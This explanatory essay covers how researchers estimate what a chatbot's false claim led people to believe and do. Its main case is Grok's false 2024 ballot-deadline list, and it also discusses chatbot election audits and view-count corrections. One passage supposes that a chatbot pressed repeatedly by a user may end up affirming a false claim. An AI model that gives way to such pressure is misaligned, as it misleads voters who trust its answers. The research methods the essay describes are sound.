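# Estimating what a chatbot's false claim made people believe and do

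## What has to be estimated, and the case of Grok's false ballot deadlines

Chatbots are programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text which words are likely to come next. Some of the chatbots' answers are false. When a false answer spreads, officials and reporters usually describe its reach, in views, shares or "millions of people". Reach doesn't measure how many people believed the answer or what they did as a result, and nobody observes those effects directly. Researchers can only estimate them afterwards, from traces in behaviour, experiments, surveys and comparisons with people who never encountered the claim. Most of the methods predate chatbots and come from epidemiology, political science and the psychology of misinformation.

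### The nine-state list

On Sunday 21 July 2024 President Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race and endorsed his vice president, Kamala Harris. Within hours people on several social media platforms were sharing an answer from Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter). The answer began "The ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election" and listed Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. Two weeks later five secretaries of state, who oversee their states' elections, quoted it in a letter to X's owner, Elon Musk (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). The Minnesota Star Tribune, in *X’s AI chatbot ‘Grok’ spread misinformation about Minnesota’s ballots* (2024), reported screenshots of a second, more playful version, in which Grok described the ballots in these states as "locked and loaded"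 and suggested that would-be candidates had perhaps "already missed the boat".

The deadline had not passed in any of the nine states. *Post says there are 9 states where Biden’s name can’t be removed* (Jindal and Sherman, 2024), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, lists the real dates, which ran from 20 August in Washington to 10 September in Indiana. Biden's name was also not yet on the ballots, because he was only the presumptive nominee and the Democratic delegates had yet to vote.

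Only subscribers to X's paid tiers, Premium and Premium+, could use Grok at the time, so first-hand exposure, meaning getting the false answer from the chatbot itself, was limited to subscribers who asked about ballot deadlines. Grok came with a disclaimer that users should verify what they read. Most people who encountered the claim probably did so second-hand, in a screenshot, a post or a news report.

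Grok's claim changed as people repeated it. *Biden CAN Be Replaced On Ballots As 2024 DNC Nominee* (Payne, 2024) preserves an Instagram post from 21 July in which the poster put a caption above Grok's list, saying that Biden's name could not come off the ballot, that nobody could be added, and that more than 130 electoral votes were "in the toilet". FOX43, a Pennsylvania television station, found an X user who had posted the nine states along with three others, Georgia, Nevada and Wisconsin. The claim had changed again by August, when Axios reported in *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* that Grok had told users Harris missed the deadline, although the answer the secretaries quoted does not mention her.

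Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, told the Minnesota Star Tribune on 25 July that the false information was getting "millions of views". The secretaries' letter of 5 August described it as "reaching millions of people". One person can view a post many times, so the number of views can exceed the number of people reached. The secretaries gave no source for the millions. They also wrote that the false information had "impacted" their 37 million constituents, which is close to the entire population of the five states, including children.

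X was slow to act. The National Association of Secretaries of State contacted the company in the first days, and a representative replied that an update would come in August and pointed to the disclaimer. Simon called this a "shoulder shrug". According to the letter, Grok went on repeating the error until 31 July. Simon had asked his counterparts in all nine listed states to sign the letter, and four agreed (Washington Post, *Secretaries of state urge Musk to fix AI chatbot*, 2024). The five secretaries wanted Grok to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, the association's information site, as ChatGPT already did. Later in August, X instead put a line above Grok's election answers pointing to Vote.gov, and the five secretaries welcomed the change (Fernando, *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*, 2024).

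Corrections had begun long before that. David Becker, who runs a nonprofit that works with election officials, called the nine-state claim "100% false" on X on the day it appeared. All nine states then told WTHR that it was wrong (*No, it is not too late to replace President Joe Biden's name*), and several posted their own notices. Posts repeating the claim still kept appearing. The Birdwatch Archive (2024), which stores the notes that X users propose for misleading posts, has a note from 28 July on one of them.

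Chatbots now reach far more people directly than Grok did that summer. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using them. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put ordinary voters' questions about ten states to the free versions of six chatbots, including Grok, in June 2026. They judged 12% of the English answers outdated or inaccurate, and so capable of misleading a voter. Grok 4.3 was accurate and complete in 66% of its answers. They had picked states with changing or disputed rules, so the national error rate is probably lower. An error rate also doesn't measure harm, because a voter has to believe a wrong answer and act on it before it causes any.

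### From answer to harm

The false answer causes harm only if it reaches someone who believes it and acts on that belief, and the action hurts somebody. Fewer people remain at each of these steps.

Most of the people lost between answer and exposure don't read the post, even if it crosses their screen. More people are lost between exposure and belief. Some know the claim is false, some distrust Grok or the person posting, and some find Becker's rebuttal underneath. Others already believed the claim. They are easy to miscount because a survey would record them as exposed and misinformed, even though the exposure didn't change what they believed.

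The belief then has to bear on something the person might do. A Trump supporter in Texas who became convinced that the Democrats had missed the deadline may have enjoyed the news and done nothing about it. Evidence from health research suggests that the link between belief and action is generally weak. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, reviews experiments, many of them on Covid-19, and concludes that misinformation has a small effect on average on what people intend to do. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* notes that intentions are a fairly strong but imperfect guide to what people actually do. These findings are a reason to expect a small effect in the Grok case, but vaccination is very different from ballot law, so the effect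 would still have to be measured.

Some actions do no harm. A person who calls the election office and learns the true date takes up five minutes of a clerk's time and ends up better informed.

Each share applies only to the people left from the previous link, so the shares multiply. In an imaginary case, a million people have a claim on their screens, half of them read it, 4% of those readers change their minds, and 10% of those who change their minds act on it. That leaves 2,000 people. If each of the three shares could be off by a factor of two, the true number could be anywhere from 250 to 16,000, so the million people who had the claim on their screens are a poor guide to how many acted on it.

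The simple chain leaves out two effects. First, people who repeat the claim expose others to it, which starts the chain again. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) compares this process to a river, in which many sources flow into one false story that then branches out to people who never saw any of the original posts. Second, a falsehood can do damage without anyone believing it. The paper gives the example of a Republican who correctly recognises nonsense from a Democrat, or the reverse, and then thinks worse of the other party. Similarly, a Minnesotan who saw through Grok's list might have lost some trust in election news generally. An estimate that counts only believers omits this damage, which is defensible if the estimator acknowledges it.

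### What would have happened anyway

Tay and colleagues define causation as the difference between a world that contains the supposed cause and a world that is identical except that the cause is missing. Only one of these worlds actually happened, and the other is the counterfactual. For a chatbot's false claim, the counterfactual is what the same people would have believed and done if the chatbot had not given the false answer.

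We still have to specify what Grok would have done instead. In *The Probability of Causation*, a statistical paper written with court cases in mind, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) call this alternative the "counterfactual foil" and hold that a causal question is imprecise until someone specifies it. Grok might have given the correct dates, sent the user to CanIVote.org, or not responded. The harm to a subscriber who asked looks larger if the foil is a correct answer than if it is silence, because a correct answer would have left them better informed. The choice of foil hardly matters for the far larger second-hand audience, since few people would have posted a screenshot of a correct filing deadline.

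Whichever foil one picks, everything else that happened before or alongside the answer stays the same, including other claims about replacing Biden. In June the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had published a draft memo on possible legal challenges to replacing him in Wisconsin, Georgia and Nevada, as Poynter (2024) recounts. In early July, with Biden still in the race, PolitiFact found posts on X claiming that the deadlines in Nevada and Wisconsin had passed, and Check Your Fact, in *Have Democrats Missed The Deadline To Remove Biden From The Ballot* (2024), examined another that added Georgia. On the morning of 21 July the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said on ABC that a switch would be "unlawful" under some states' rules. A meme about 100 million ballots already filled in with the wrong name circulated on Instagram and Threads that day and the next, according to another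 PolitiFact (2024) check. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Al Schmidt is putting pressure on Elon Musk* notes that other users falsely claimed Harris was ineligible because of where her parents were born.

A person who believed on 25 July that it was too late to replace Biden could have got the idea from half a dozen places. People were already debating whether Harris was a legitimate candidate before Grok's list appeared, and the Speaker of the House was among them. The Washington Post wrote that Grok's messages "spurred a public conversation" about her legitimacy, but they may have added to an existing one.

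Wisconsin, Nevada and Georgia are not on Grok's list, which helps somewhat in separating its influence from that of other sources. The general belief that the Democrats had run out of time had many sources, but few would have led someone to believe that Minnesota's deadline in particular had passed. An investigator therefore has a better chance of isolating Grok's contribution by asking about Minnesota or New Mexico than by asking about the whole country. Ohio, Alabama and Washington are worse places to look because their deadlines really had clashed with the date of the Democratic convention. All three had made arrangements to get round the problem, but a resident might half remember a true news story about it from the spring.

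The same screenshots can support different estimates, depending on where Grok's list of passed deadlines came from. When asked which deadlines had passed, Grok cited an X post published that Sunday by the conservative pundit Evan Kilgore, according to Gadgetblog's *X’s Grok chatbot is misleading voters about the presidential election*, a repost of an Engadget article. Grok was designed to draw on popular posts, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI explained in a Guardian report that the Taipei Times (2024) reprinted. If Kilgore got the list from somewhere else, his post would have circulated without Grok, and the chatbot's contribution was to repeat it and add whatever authority a chatbot's answer carries. If he copied it from an earlier Grok answer, Grok was indirectly citing itself, and his readers should be counted as second-hand exposures.

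A person's false belief can also have several causes. Suppose a voter saw the claim from both Johnson and Grok. If neither alone would have convinced her, she would not have believed the claim without both, so each was fully a cause. If either alone would have convinced her, she would have believed the claim without Grok, so Grok's effect on her is zero, even though she read its answer and agreed with it. The effects of separate sources therefore need not add up to the number of people who ended up believing the claim, and dividing the blame into percentages is usually a mistake.

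### Making the question precise

"What did Grok's false answer do?" has no numerical answer as it stands. Researchers who review medical evidence have a routine for such questions, known as PICO, which obliges them to name a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome; *Psychological interventions countering misinformation in social media* used it to decide which studies to include. For a false claim the claim takes the place of the intervention, and it helps to add a period, because beliefs fade and events overtake them. Applied to Grok, the routine might give this:

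| Element | As usually reported | A version one could estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | False election information | The presidential ballot deadline has passed in the reader's own state |
| Population | Millions of people | Adults in the nine listed states who met Grok's list, first-hand or second-hand |
| Outcome | Misled | Believes that the Democrats can no longer put a new candidate on that state's ballot |
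| Period | Unstated | Exposure from 21 July 2024, belief as it stood on 5 August |
| Comparison | Unstated | The same people, had Grok given no list and every other rumour gone on as before |

Every row involves a choice that someone else could reasonably make differently. The nine states are a natural population for estimating belief, but an estimate of lost donations should cover the whole country, because a donor in California had as much reason to be discouraged as one in Ohio. The estimate also depends on the date. On 22 July a false belief about the deadline could still be fresh and unchallenged, but hardly anyone could still have held it once the states had printed Harris's name on their ballots. Estimates for July and November could therefore both be right, even though they would differ enormously.

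The outcome takes the most thought to define. Grok's error concerned the deadline for parties to name their candidates, not when or where anyone could vote, which is why the Guardian called it "relatively low-stakes". A Democrat who believed the nominee would be missing from nine ballots might have put off a donation or decided against volunteering. But an alarmed supporter might have given more, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Anyone might have repeated the claim or asked an election office about it. Some people did ask, because Simon's office received requests to check the posts. But people who ask for a fact-check mostly have doubts, so these requests, the only action on record, are evidence of exposure but only weak evidence of belief.

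Grok's answer could have led to lost votes in one way. It opened by referring to "the ballot deadline" without specifying whose. Someone who saw that sentence without the question might have thought this was the deadline to register or to request a mail ballot, and given up on voting. Captions like the one on Instagram, which mentioned Biden's name, would have prevented most such misreadings. Simon worried about a future error over voting hours or absentee ballots, which suggests that he knew of no case of voters being misled in this way. Any list of possible outcomes should include this one, with a small estimate.

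### An average effect and a single misled person

Even a good estimate of the effect per exposure, the average change that one exposure causes relative to the counterfactual, does not show how a particular person was affected. *Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) illustrates this with childcare. A child either goes or stays at home, so nobody can compare the two outcomes for the same child, but the average effect over many children can be measured.

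Dawid and colleagues show how much can be inferred about an individual from an average effect. In their example, a large randomised trial finds that 30% of people with headaches recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. Let x be the share of people who would recover with aspirin but not without it. The trial shows only that x is between 18%, the difference between the two groups' recovery rates, and 30%, the share who recover with aspirin. Ann is among that 30%, so the probability that aspirin caused her recovery is x divided by 0.30, which is between 60% and 100%. In general, the lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the risk ratio, is the outcome rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed.

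Suppose that 6% of people who encountered Grok's list believe their state's deadline has passed, and that 4% would have believed it without the list. The effect per exposure is then two percentage points, or 2,000 extra believers for every 100,000 people exposed. The risk ratio is 1.5, so for any one of the 6,000 believers in that group, the probability that Grok was responsible is between one third and one. It is one third if the list never turned anyone against the claim. If the list did put some people off, perhaps because they saw Grok's name on it and grew suspicious, it must have persuaded more than 2,000 others to produce the same net gain. The average effect is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

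Even those limits hold only if exposure was as good as random, and on social media it is not. People who follow partisan accounts were more likely to see the list and to believe its claims already, so simply comparing people who saw it with people who did not would mistake some existing beliefs for Grok's effect.

For most purposes the net figure is enough. A regulator deciding how much effort to spend on chatbot errors needs to know about the 2,000 but doesn't need their names. A court hearing one person's complaint needs the other quantity, and more detail about that person helps less than one might hope. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that even under ideal conditions, observing the steps between cause and effect may tighten the limits on that quantity only modestly. A Minnesotan might prove that she saw the screenshot on Monday, believed it on Tuesday and cancelled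 a donation on Wednesday, but she might also have watched Mike Johnson on Sunday and would perhaps have cancelled anyway.

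## Counting the people who saw the false answer

An estimate of harm starts from the number of people exposed, and an error in that number affects every later step. The chatbot's owner has server records of first-hand exposure. Evidence of second-hand exposure is scattered across social media, news sites and private messages, and outsiders can search only some of it. Most investigators have to work without the best records.

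### Conversation logs

The company that runs a chatbot keeps its users' questions and the chatbot's answers, at least for a time, so it can search those logs for the false claim and count the accounts that received it. The logs are by far the best source for counting people who saw the claim first-hand. An xAI engineer could probably have found out in an afternoon how many subscribers got the nine-state list between 21 and 31 July 2024, but no such count is public.

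Even logs need some care. A search for "deadline has passed" misses answers that word the claim differently, and it picks up true statements about other deadlines. Researchers can estimate both errors by reading random samples by hand. If the search returns 20,000 answers, and 400 of 500 sampled ones contain the falsehood, the corrected count is 16,000, plus an estimate of the missed answers based on a second sample from those the search did not return. The number of accounts also differs from the number of people, since some people have two accounts and some families share one. Users may have deleted relevant conversations. A log shows that the company delivered an answer, but not whether the user read past the first line. Logs also leave out the screenshots users post, which were probably the main way the false claim reached people in the Grok case.

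The company has an interest in a low number, so it would be better if somebody else did the counting. In most of the world, an outsider needs the company's consent or a court order to get the data. The EU also gives researchers access under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and search engines. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access. Researchers without commercial interests, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is already publicly visible on the service. To get internal data, they must become "vetted researchers", who belong to a research institution, study a systemic risk in the EU (such as harm to elections) and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU establishment decides on their applications, normally within 80 working days.

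The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the digital society, lists personalised recommendation histories and internal documents among the data that vetted researchers can request. Including conversation logs seems a small extension. They are more private, but the rules let a regulator require researchers to work inside a secure system from which no data leaves.

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated for having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and until then researchers have no right under Article 40 to its data.

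Nobody yet knows how much of ChatGPT the Digital Services Act designation covers. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only some of its users, and that the chat function often answers without searching. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but leave the question open. Researchers may therefore have a stronger claim to data about a false answer that ChatGPT took from a web page than about one it produced from training alone. Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital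 Services Act*, his notes on a September conference, that the law has no category for very large AI services, so the search engine label is a stopgap.

Researchers have been slow to get data even from the services that the law has covered from the start. They have been able to apply for internal data since 29 October 2025. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch applied in the first week for Google's data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI-written summary. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team explains what it got wrong in a failed application from the first wave. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under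 review* that an official acknowledged a day later that no researcher had obtained any data. That may have changed by September, when Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access.

Article 40 would have been little help with Grok's list. X is a designated platform, but the research has to concern risks in the EU, and a false deadline in Minnesota is very unlikely to qualify. The process would also have been too slow. A decision can take eighty working days, or sixteen weeks, so even if the procedure had existed, researchers who applied on 22 July 2024 might have waited until 11 November, six days after the election.

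### Donated chats and browsing panels

Users of most large chatbots can download their histories, and researchers can ask volunteers to donate them. A donated history shows the exact wording and date of the false answer. It also shows what the user typed next, which matters because someone who replied "are you sure?" was exposed in a different way from someone who thanked the chatbot and left.

Few people donate their chat histories, and those who do differ from those who refuse. They may also remove embarrassing conversations first. A single false claim is also rare in any sample of ordinary chats. Suppose 2,000 randomly chosen users donate their histories and the claim appears in none of them. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the upper 95% limit on the true share of users who received the claim is three divided by the sample size, or 0.15%. If the chatbot has 50 million users,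 as many as 75,000 could still have received it. Researchers are more likely to find the claim if they recruit the people most likely to have asked, such as politically interested X subscribers in the nine states, but they then need to know how many such people there are.

Browsing panels are larger. In these panels, market research companies pay people to install software that records the web pages they visit. The record doesn't depend on memory, and it exists before anyone knows which claim will matter. An ordinary panel shows that someone opened a chatbot's site but not what the chatbot answered, and it often misses phone apps. It works better for second-hand exposure through news articles, because each article has its own address. Social media posts also have their own addresses, but the software doesn't record a post that a panel member only scrolls past in a feed.

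Some panels do capture the conversations. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* draws on a panel of more than 150 million conversations. Evertune built the panel for marketing, because it sells companies help with how they appear in chatbots' answers. In August 2026 it counted roughly 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats, and roughly 40,000 specifically about November's midterm elections.

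Surveys offer a rough check on those counts. In a poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 9% of voters had at some point used AI to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a survey suggesting that 13% of eligible British voters may have done the same. Nine percent of the roughly 170 million registered American voters is some 15 million people. At 40,000 prompts a week, they would need about seven years to ask one question each about the midterms. The poll covers politics in general and August is early in a campaign, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the size of the gap suggests that 40,000 is a count within the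 panel and that the national number is far larger. Multiplying 40,000 by an error rate to estimate how many Americans were misled could give a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Surveys probably underestimate how many people see AI answers of any kind, because many people who read AI-written summaries of search results wouldn't think of that as using AI. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a figure of 60% for Americans who read these summaries.

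### From views to people

The usual evidence for second-hand exposure is a public view count, such as the one X shows under a post. Adding up the views of all copies is much harder, because somebody has to find the copies first. X ended free access to its research interface for academics in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow posts on its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In the EU, researchers have a right to public data, but the Weizenbaum Institute lists stalled requests, inconsistent application forms and poor data among the obstacles in the first year. Screenshots are even harder to find, because a text search for "ballot deadline" misses a picture of those words unless the researcher has software that reads text in images.

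Suppose that someone has found all the copies and added up their views. Three corrections lead from that total to a number of people who read the claim:

readers = V × (1 − b) ÷ f × r

Here V is the total number of views, b is the share of views from automated accounts, f is the average number of views per person, and r is the share of people who read at least one copy.

The platform may already have filtered out some automated views, but outsiders can't check how many. Repeat views occur when someone opens the same post on a laptop and again on a phone or, more often, sees the same screenshot posted by several accounts. To correct for repeat views, advertisers divide the number of times an advertisement was shown ("impressions") by the average number of times each person saw it ("frequency") to get the number of people who saw it ("reach"). The platform could report the number of distinct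 accounts that viewed each post, but adding those numbers together would count some people more than once. If 400,000 people saw one copy and 300,000 saw another, the two copies together reached between 400,000 and 700,000 people. For a political rumour, the total is likely to be well below 700,000, since the same keen followers of politics tend to see both copies.

The last correction is for posts that people scroll past. A platform can count a view when the post appears on the screen, but a list of nine states in small type inside a picture takes several seconds to read. The share r should be a share of people rather than views, because a person who ignores the first three copies may read the fourth.

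If the false claim got 3 million views and 10% of them were automated, people accounted for 2.7 million. At an average of 2.5 views per person, about 1.1 million people had the claim on their screens, and if 40% of them read it, it had about 430,000 readers. But the automated share, the views per person and the share who read the claim are all guesses. If 30% of views were automated, each person averaged five views and 15% read the claim, the estimate would be 63,000 readers. If 5% were automated, each person averaged 1.5 views and 60% read it, the estimate would be 1.14 million, about 18 times as high for the same view count.

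An estimate of what people came to believe about their own state should count only the readers who live in the nine states on Grok's list. A little over a quarter of Americans live in those states. If all 430,000 readers were Americans, spread across the states in proportion to population, about 120,000 of them would have read a false claim about their own state.

The phrase was "millions of views" in Steve Simon's interview of 25 July and "millions of people" in the secretaries' letter eleven days later. Under the middle assumptions, the claim needs 5.6 million views to appear on two million people's screens, and about 14 million for two million people to read it. The views may have grown that much in those eleven days, but it is at least as likely that someone drafting the letter treated the two phrases as equivalent.

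View counts can also be too low, because they leave out people who encounter the claim in group chats, on television or in conversations at work. And they include views of posts that quote the claim to debunk it. An investigator should count those views separately, since a reader who sees the claim and its refutation together is unlikely to react like one who sees the claim alone.

### The audits of the 2026 midterms

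Researchers who can't see what a chatbot told its users can run an audit, in which they ask several chatbots a set of test questions and work out how often the answers are wrong. Multiplying the error rate by the number of questions real users ask gives an estimate of how many wrong answers people received. Anyone with a modest budget can run an audit, and several groups did so before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

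De la Fuente and colleagues carried out theirs for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism. They wrote 20 prompts for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, and put each prompt once to each of six chatbots, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions about topics such as registration, identification and voting by mail. The researchers consulted current and former election officials to make these realistic, and compiled the correct answers from official sources beforehand. The other five were leading questions containing a false or misleading claim, for instance about voting machines. A language model flagged possible errors in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts made the judgements.

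The headline figure of 12% misleading answers covers only the English answers to ordinary questions, which were 900 of the 2,400 answers. In Spanish the figure was 18%. The chatbots did much better on the leading questions, refuting the false claim in 91% of the English answers and affirming it in only 1%. The researchers queried five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards found in the companies' consumer apps, so voters may have received somewhat different answers.

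Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger audit from the firm Dewey Digital. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives interim results from 151,872 answers by seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions were popular Google autocomplete suggestions, used word for word, and covered every candidate in 63 close races. Most of the question categories concerned candidates and their policies rather than how to vote. In an October sample of answers on voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. More than half of the faulty answers therefore contained a mistake that the researchers didn't expect to cause voters problems,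 so the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error.

Other audits produced very different rates. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) covers a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates of up to 48% on basic information. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Google's AI. In follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, the error rates of both had fallen to zero, as the news site CyberScoop reported, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. These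 results don't contradict one another, because the audits asked different questions and counted different things as errors, but none of them gives an overall error rate for chatbots on elections.

### Weighting the error rate by use

A simple average of chatbots' error rates gives each chatbot equal weight, even though people use some more than others. The error rate users encounter is each chatbot's error rate multiplied by its share of the questions, summed over all chatbots. This rate is lower than the simple average when the more popular chatbots are more accurate.

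The table assumes a million questions from voters and applies the share of English answers to ordinary questions that were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues. Each chatbot's share of use is also assumed, but it follows Evertune's finding that 70 to 85% of people who asked about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT, with Gemini second.

| Chatbot | Flawed answers in the audit | Assumed share of questions | Flawed answers per million questions |
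|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 11% | 78% | 85,800 |
| Gemini | 16% | 15% | 24,000 |
| Grok | 34% | 2% | 6,800 |
| Claude | 36% | 2% | 7,200 |
| Meta AI | 39% | 2% | 7,800 |
| DeepSeek | 37% | 1% | 3,700 |
| All six | 29% (simple average) | 100% | 135,300 |

The simple average would give about 288,000 flawed answers. The weighted rate of 13.5% is less than half as high and gives 135,300. Most of these still come from ChatGPT, the most accurate of the six, because so many people use it. More than half of the flawed answers in the audit were merely incomplete, so not all of these answers were dangerous. Reweighting the 12% rate of misleading answers in the same way would require each chatbot's rate of outdated and inaccurate answers.

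The correction is smaller for the Innovating for the Public Good study. According to Gardner, a third of Claude's answers about voting were faulty, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT receives most of the questions, the weighted rate should be closer to 10% than to 13.9%.

The weights have errors too. Evertune's percentages count the people who asked, not the questions they asked, and a panel may easily miss a chatbot that people use inside another app, as many use Meta AI. If Meta AI received 20% of the questions and ChatGPT 60%, the weighted rate in the table would rise from 13.5% to nearly 19%. Search summaries are a bigger problem. If they reach several times as many voters as the chatbots do, an estimate for all AI answers depends mainly on the error rate of Google's summaries, which de la Fuente and colleagues didn't test.

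### Test questions and real questions

Weighting results by chatbot does not account for how often people ask each question. Auditors choose questions that are important, difficult or likely to expose a fault, and they count each one once, however many people ask it. Suppose 90% of real questions are easy, such as the date of the election, and chatbots get 2% of them wrong. The other 10% are hard, and chatbots get 30% of those wrong. Users would then receive wrong answers 4.8% of the time, but an audit with equal numbers of easy and hard questions would give an error rate of 16%.

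Dewey Digital took its questions from Google's autocomplete, which brings the wording closer to what people really type. But people type those questions into a search engine, and a chatbot user is more likely to write several sentences with personal details, such as having moved house in September. The wording of a question can change what the answer includes. In Utah, voters are supposed to write a four-digit identifier on a mail ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the identifier is missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, 4 of 36 answers did. Auditors who asked only direct questions would have missed most of these omissions.

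Real conversations also last longer. The researchers call their findings an "encouraging best-case scenario" because a user who keeps pressing a false claim might eventually get the chatbot to agree. But they also chose difficult states, which raises the measured error rate, so it's hard to tell whether the audit's overall figure is too high or too low.

### One falsehood among many

Estimating the effect of one false claim, such as that a ballot deadline has passed, requires the number of people who asked a question that could prompt it and the probability that the chatbot then made the claim. The chatbot's overall error rate is nearly useless for this, because a rate of 13.9% could mean 139 different mistakes in a thousand answers or the same mistake 139 times.

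A common error can reach fewer people than a rare one, as two errors from the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues illustrate. Five of the six chatbots gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a signature that officials couldn't verify. Meta AI, in two answers, gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. If 3,000 Arizonans asked about signatures and 80% got the old deadline, 2,400 people would see that error. If 2 million people asked Meta AI when the election was and 1% got the wrong date, 20,000 would see it.

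Auditors can measure the probability that a chatbot makes a particular false claim by asking it the same question many times. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once. That is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of questions, but not the probability for any single question, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. If 30 of 100 repetitions produce the false claim, the true probability is probably between 21% and 39%. Varying the wording as users would is as important as repeating the question.

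Investigators have to repeat the question while the chatbot is still making the error. Grok stopped giving the nine-state list on 31 July 2024, so an investigator who started in August could not have measured how often it had done so. Keeping an old version of the model would only partly have solved this, because Grok also drew on that week's posts on X. This is a practical reason for the continuous monitoring that *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for. With a daily archive of answers to common election questions, investigators could look up how often a chatbot made a claim on the dates in question. Without an archive they have only screenshots, and people tend to post an answer because it is striking, so the number of screenshots is a poor guide to how often the chatbot gave it.

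## Finding actions that only the false answer would explain

An investigator who can't count exposures well can start with what people did. Most actions are poor evidence, because people cancel donations and phone election offices for many reasons. But hardly anyone would take a few actions without having met the false claim. For example, a reader who asks a librarian for a book that does not exist must have got the title from somewhere. Such actions are the most direct evidence of what a false answer did, because anyone who takes one has already seen the claim and believed it.

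### Why a simple count can be enough

It is usually hard to know how many people would have acted anyway. For an action that little besides the false answer would explain, that number is close to zero, so misjudging it barely changes the estimate. Suppose a company gets 200 requests in a month for a service it has never offered, and estimates that it would have had two without the chatbot. It would then attribute 198 requests to the chatbot. If it would actually have had ten, the correct figure is 190.

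Suppose the same 200 people call an election office that normally gets 10,000 calls a month. That total typically varies by about 100 in either direction by chance, and a court ruling or a television debate can change it much more. The 200 extra calls would look like a slightly busy month, even though the chatbot's effect is as large as before.

A near-zero background also makes it easier to judge whether the false answer caused one particular person's request. If 200 requests arrive when two were expected, the risk ratio is 100, so the probability that the false answer caused any one request is at least 99%, compared with at least one third in the invented Grok example. Exposure is rarely random, so the expected count may be too low, but even if the true background were five times higher, the lower limit would be 95%.

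To estimate the number of believers from a count of actions, an investigator has to divide the count by the share of believers who act and by the share of actions that somebody records. If one believer in ten makes a request and the company logs half the requests, 200 logged requests correspond to about 4,000 believers. Both shares are usually guesses, so it is safer to remove repeat requests from the same people and treat the remaining count as the minimum number of believers.

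### Soundslice's error logs

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that musicians can edit and play back. Its founder, Adrian Holovaty, checks the error logs for images the scanner handles badly. Holovaty (2025) recounts in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that in the first half of 2025 he began finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the logs. They contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written in ordinary keyboard characters, and Soundslice had never supported it. He could not explain the screenshots for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played.

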